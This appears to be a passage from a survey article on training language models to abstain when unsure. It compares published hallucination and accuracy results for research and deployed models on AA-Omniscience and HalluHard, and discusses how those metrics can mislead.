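Training clearly taught the model to respond to the accuracy target, and average accuracy rose with the target. But the model met the 90% target only 12.6% of the time, oddly less often than the 100% target, which it met 23.6% of the time. A fully correct biography also meets the 90% target, so a user who wants 90% accuracy would get it more often by asking for 100%.

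The loss of detail is harder to measure. In Gong and colleagues' plot of accuracy against informativeness, the trained model gives somewhat more information than the prompted one at the same accuracy, though the curves are close. They define informativeness in one place as supported facts relative to length, and in another as the number of facts "whether correct or not". Under the second definition, the six errors in the longer of the two example biographies count towards its informativeness. The experiments covered only biographies and one 7-billion-parameter model, so they don't show whether the control works elsewhere or how it affects other skills.

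### Exploring freely and committing cautiously

Wen Luo and colleagues leave the balance fixed but change where the model is cautious. A reasoning model considers many possibilities before it answers, and doubtful ones often end up in the answer. Their method lets the model keep exploring, has it label each reasoning step as reliable or unreliable, and trains it to build the answer from the reliable steps.

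To create the examples, they used VeriScore to measure the share of supported claims in each reasoning step, and labelled a step reliable if that share reached a threshold. GPT-5 then rewrote the original answer, removing or softening whatever depended on unreliable steps and adding nothing new. In a sample of 1,000, this raised the average factuality score from 67.8% to 79.8%. The model was trained on 5,000 such examples by ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Smaller models then went through a second stage, in which they wrote their own responses and learned to match a larger trained model's next-token probabilities.

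| Model and training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, none | 60.2% | 79.4% | 65.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, labelled reasoning | 70.8% | 73.1% | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, with second stage | 69.7% | 76.8% | 70.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 62.9% | 67.7% | 61.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, labelled reasoning | 70.4% | 79.0% | 71.8 |

For Qwen3-8B, the first stage raised precision by 10.6 points and lowered recall by 6.4. The second stage recovered more than half of the lost recall and lowered precision by about one point. Llama improved on both precision and recall. A model trained to abstain from whole answers did far worse, with an F1 of 30.2 for Qwen3-8B, because it could withhold an entire biography over one doubtful date.

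Recall probably understates the lost detail, because it stops at 100% once an answer reaches K supported claims. If K is 20, a model that cuts its true claims from 40 to 20 still scores 100%. The trained Qwen3-8B wrote answers 63% shorter, while its reasoning shrank by only 12%. Average counts of true claims, like those for the binary reward, would show how much detail users lose. The shorter answers cut the average response time from 58 seconds to 37.

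On Vicuna QA, an open-ended chat test, judges mostly preferred the trained models for fluency and coherence as well as accuracy. Scores on PopQA and GPQA also rose. These tests cover a narrower range of general skills than the ten benchmarks used for the binary reward, and neither set measures story writing separately.

The labels appear to control the length of the answers. When Wen Luo and colleagues relabelled unreliable steps as reliable, the model wrote longer answers, and when they relabelled reliable steps as unreliable, it wrote shorter ones. An application could in principle adjust the labels to give each user more or less detail from the same model. However, the experiment measured only length, so it is unknown how many of the restored claims were true.

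## Deployed models compared on AA-Omniscience, from November 2025 to December 2026

Most of the experiments so far used small models that researchers trained for the purpose. The assistants people use every day are much larger, and developers seldom disclose how they trained these models to abstain. Outsiders can still compare them by asking them the same questions, as Artificial Analysis has done with AA-Omniscience since November 2025.

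### How the test works

The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. One requires the heating value of a type of coal coke to one decimal place. The models answer without documents or a search engine. Jackson and colleagues tell each model to give just the answer and to be clear if it doesn't know, because that is better than getting it wrong. They don't tell it the penalty for a wrong answer, so a model can't adjust to a stated threshold in the way Kalai and colleagues propose.

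A second language model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The net score is

100 × (R − W),

so abstentions and partial answers count as zero, and answering pays when the model is more than 50% sure. "Hallucination rate" here always means W / (1 − R), the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not fully correct.

The grading is strict in places. "1.5" counts as wrong if the answer is software version 1.5.0. In another of the grader's examples, a model asked who first proposed a thought experiment about fake barns replies that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The correct answer is Ginet, but the reply counts as not attempted, so a useful hedge scores no higher than a plain "I don't know".

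GPT-5 generated the questions from authoritative sources, and Jackson and colleagues tried them on models from several developers to make sure the questions were hard enough. As with TruthfulQA, the test may therefore understate how much abstaining on easier questions reduces a model's helpfulness.

### The launch results

The table shows four of the 36 models tested at launch. The shares of wrong and other replies are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rate or, for Claude 4.1 Opus, from the net score.

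| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | just above 0 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | about −6 |

GPT-5's share of right answers was 3 percentage points higher than Claude 4.1 Opus's, and its share of wrong answers was about 18 points higher. It therefore scores higher overall only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about a sixth of the credit for a right one.

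Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate and abstained far more often than the other models, but it still gave more wrong answers than right ones.

Only three models scored above zero, so a model that never answered would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a future version could deduct half a point for an error instead of a full point.

### Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro

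Some developers have since reduced wrong answers sharply while losing few right ones. The clearest example is a pair of Google models in the data that Jackson and colleagues published in March 2026. The table also includes two models from the Chinese company Z.ai.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.9% | 40.1% | 4.0% | 90.9% | 16 |
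| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.3% | 22.3% | 22.4% | 49.9% | 33 |
| GLM-4.7 | 29.3% | 63.9% | 6.9% | 90.3% | −35 |
| GLM-5 | 26.9% | 24.9% | 48.3% | 34.0% | 2 |

Gemini's hallucination rate fell by 41 points. (The figures for Gemini 3 Pro were slightly different at its launch. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a net score of 13, and *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gave a hallucination rate of 88%, which would make the fall 38 points.)

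The newer Gemini's share of right answers was 0.7 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, and its share of wrong answers was 17.8 points lower, so it lost one right answer for about every 27 wrong ones it avoided. If Gemini 3 Pro had withheld the same number of answers at random, its accuracy would have fallen by nearly 11 points. GLM lost one right answer for about every 16 wrong ones it avoided.

As with the two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the newer Gemini may know more than the older one, and the right answers it gained would then hide some of those it withheld. Google has not disclosed what it changed in training, so the comparison shows what a deployed model can achieve but not which method produced the result.

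Users can ignore that problem because they only need to know which model answers better. If two models are equally accurate, the one that makes 44% fewer errors is better for nearly any purpose. Slightly higher accuracy also didn't make up for guessing. In April 2026, according to Jackson and colleagues, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, but a net score of only 20, compared with 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This implies that GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of the questions wrongly.

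### One model at several levels of effort

The March data also include runs of the same model with different amounts of reasoning, for several models. A model's training is the same in each of its runs, so comparing them avoids differences in knowledge between models.

| Model and reasoning effort | Right | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, none | 29.1% | 64.0% | 6.9% | 90% |
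| GPT-5.1, high | 37.6% | 32.0% | 30.4% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2, none | 29.3% | 43.0% | 27.7% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 37.7% | 37.7% | 24.6% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2, extra high | 43.8% | 44.8% | 11.4% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.5, none | 22.9% | 36.9% | 40.2% | 48% |
| Kimi K2.5, reasoning | 34.3% | 42.4% | 23.3% | 65% |

Reasoning halved GPT-5.1's wrong answers and increased its right ones. Raising GPT-5.2's reasoning effort from medium to extra high added 6.1 points of right answers and 7.1 points of wrong ones, much like the change from o1 to o3 on PersonQA. The longer reasoning seems to have produced more candidate answers, and the model gave many of them even though they were more likely to be wrong than right.

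A hallucination rate can thus change by 19 points or more without any retraining. Still, a different setting is unlikely to be the only reason Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, because Gemini 3 Pro's rate was well above 50% at both low effort (85%) and high effort (91%).

### Version 1.1 and the December 2026 results

By September 2026 the leading models were well above the launch scores. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra a net score of 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 43, with 67% accuracy.

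Artificial Analysis replaced the test in October with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company dropped questions that had become too easy, removed the 600 it had published, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. Scores on the two versions are not comparable.

Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in December 2026, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. Part of its 24-point gain over Fable 5.1 could come from the new questions. But most models scored lower on version 1.1 than on version 1, so easier questions probably don't explain the gain.

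The net score is R − W, so Fable 5.2 answered about 79 − 67 = 12% of the questions wrongly. The remaining 9% were abstentions and partial answers. Its hallucination rate was therefore

12 / (100 − 79) = 57%,

or somewhere between 51% and 63%, given that the published figures are rounded. The same results give an error rate of about 13% among the questions it attempted. All of these figures are correct, but "hallucinates 57% of the time" would badly mislead anyone who took it to mean that most of the model's answers are false. The model knows most of the answers, and when it doesn't, it still guesses wrongly more often than not.

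### What a low hallucination rate can hide

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, had the lowest hallucination rate in December, 4%. The ranking by net score puts an upper limit on its accuracy. Three settings of Claude Fable 5.2 took the top three places, and the third scored 64, so Carbon scored at most 64. With a hallucination rate of 4%, that means its accuracy was at most about 66%, at least 13 points below that of Fable 5.2 at its best setting.

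Which of the two is better depends on how far below the limit Carbon is. If it gets 66% right, it scores higher than Fable 5.2 once the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.2 times the reward for a right one. If it gets only 40% right, the penalty would have to be about four times as large.

A model can have a low hallucination rate because it rarely answers. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis recorded a rate of 1% for the much smaller MiniCPM5-1B, the lowest of any model on version 1. Other models with 1 to 1.2 billion parameters had answered between 4% and 7% of the questions correctly in March. If MiniCPM5-1B's accuracy is similar, it abstains on more than nine questions in ten. With 5% of its answers right and 1% wrong, as shares of all questions, its net score would be 4, better than GPT-5's at launch, but it would be nearly useless as a source of facts.

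Most of those other small models had rates above 65% because they guessed. MiniCPM5-1B behaves differently, but its low rate can't show whether it abstains with good judgement or simply abstains almost every time. To find out, researchers would need to make it answer every question and check how many of the answers it had withheld were right.

Artificial Analysis's general ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. Including a penalty for guessing in a general ranking is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, but the formula can also penalise knowledge.

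If Claude Fable 5.2 learned the answers to 1% of the questions, all of which it now abstains on, its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, adding 0.10 points to the Index. Its wrong answers would stay at 12%, but its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20, subtracting 0.14 points. Its Index score would therefore fall by 0.04 points, even though it gave more right answers and no more wrong ones. The net score doesn't have this flaw and would rise from 67 to 68.

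### Whether abstention carries over to longer answers

A model that abstains on short questions may still invent details in a long answer. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests longer answers with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model reads the answers and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The tested model must cite sources for its factual claims.

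For the first three subjects, the grading procedure checks five claims from each answer against their cited sources, using the full text where possible. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For example, one model cited the SimpleQA paper to support the claim that SimpleQA's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper requires answers that don't change over time. For programming, the hallucination rate is the share of answers that contain an invented package, function or argument.

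The next table compares eight models on both tests, using the March 2026 data for AA-Omniscience. The HalluHard column is the average over the four subjects, without web search. The reasoning settings may not match exactly.

| Model | AA-Omniscience, W / (1 − R) | AA-Omniscience, W / (R + W) | HalluHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 26% | 55% | 79.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 47% | 50% | 65.6% |
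| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 42% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61% | 50% | 53.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 72% | 63% | 80.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82% | 62% | 76.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 90% | 69% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 42% | 61.9% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku goes from the best of the eight to the second worst. The two rates measure different things, so this change doesn't show that its caution disappears in long answers. HalluHard divides unsupported claims by the claims a model makes, so facts the model declines to state aren't counted. The closest equivalent on AA-Omniscience is the error rate among attempted answers, in the middle column.

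By that measure the two tests agree fairly well. The four models with the lowest error rates among attempted answers also have the lowest rates on HalluHard. Haiku is among the other four on both tests. It has less factual knowledge than the larger models, and although abstaining prevented many wrong answers on AA-Omniscience, the answers it did give were still unreliable.

HalluHard is also stricter about what counts as a hallucination, since a true claim fails if its citation is wrong. On the research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 cited a wrong or non-existent source for 38.6% of its claims, but 84.0% failed overall. In more than half of the failures, then, the source was real but didn't support the claim.

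Web search cut the average rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2, although Claude did slightly worse on programming when it could search. On subjects that required citations, errors also tended to accumulate over a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer appeared again in later ones.

Fan and colleagues then tested when models abstain by asking 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some invented and others real but obscure. The models abstained more often on the invented items and tended to guess about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training data usually includes a little about an obscure item, enough to prompt a guess. If so, models should guess less often about an invented person, such as Dr Mara Venn, than about a minor nineteenth-century mayor.

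In the same experiment, reasoning made GPT-5.2 abstain more but tended to make the DeepSeek models abstain less. On AA-Omniscience, by contrast, medium reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's share of abstentions and partial answers from 27.7% to 24.6%, while reasoning raised DeepSeek V3.2's from 4.9% to 12.2%. The effect of reasoning evidently depends on the questions as well as the model, so generalising from any one test is risky.

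The models abstained far more often on the short questions than in the long answers. This supports the worry about longer work better than Haiku's change of rank does, because the same researchers observed both the short and the long answers. The comparison is still not clean, because the subjects differed and the long-answer prompts required citations for factual claims, which may have led the models to supply a source when they should have admitted they had none.
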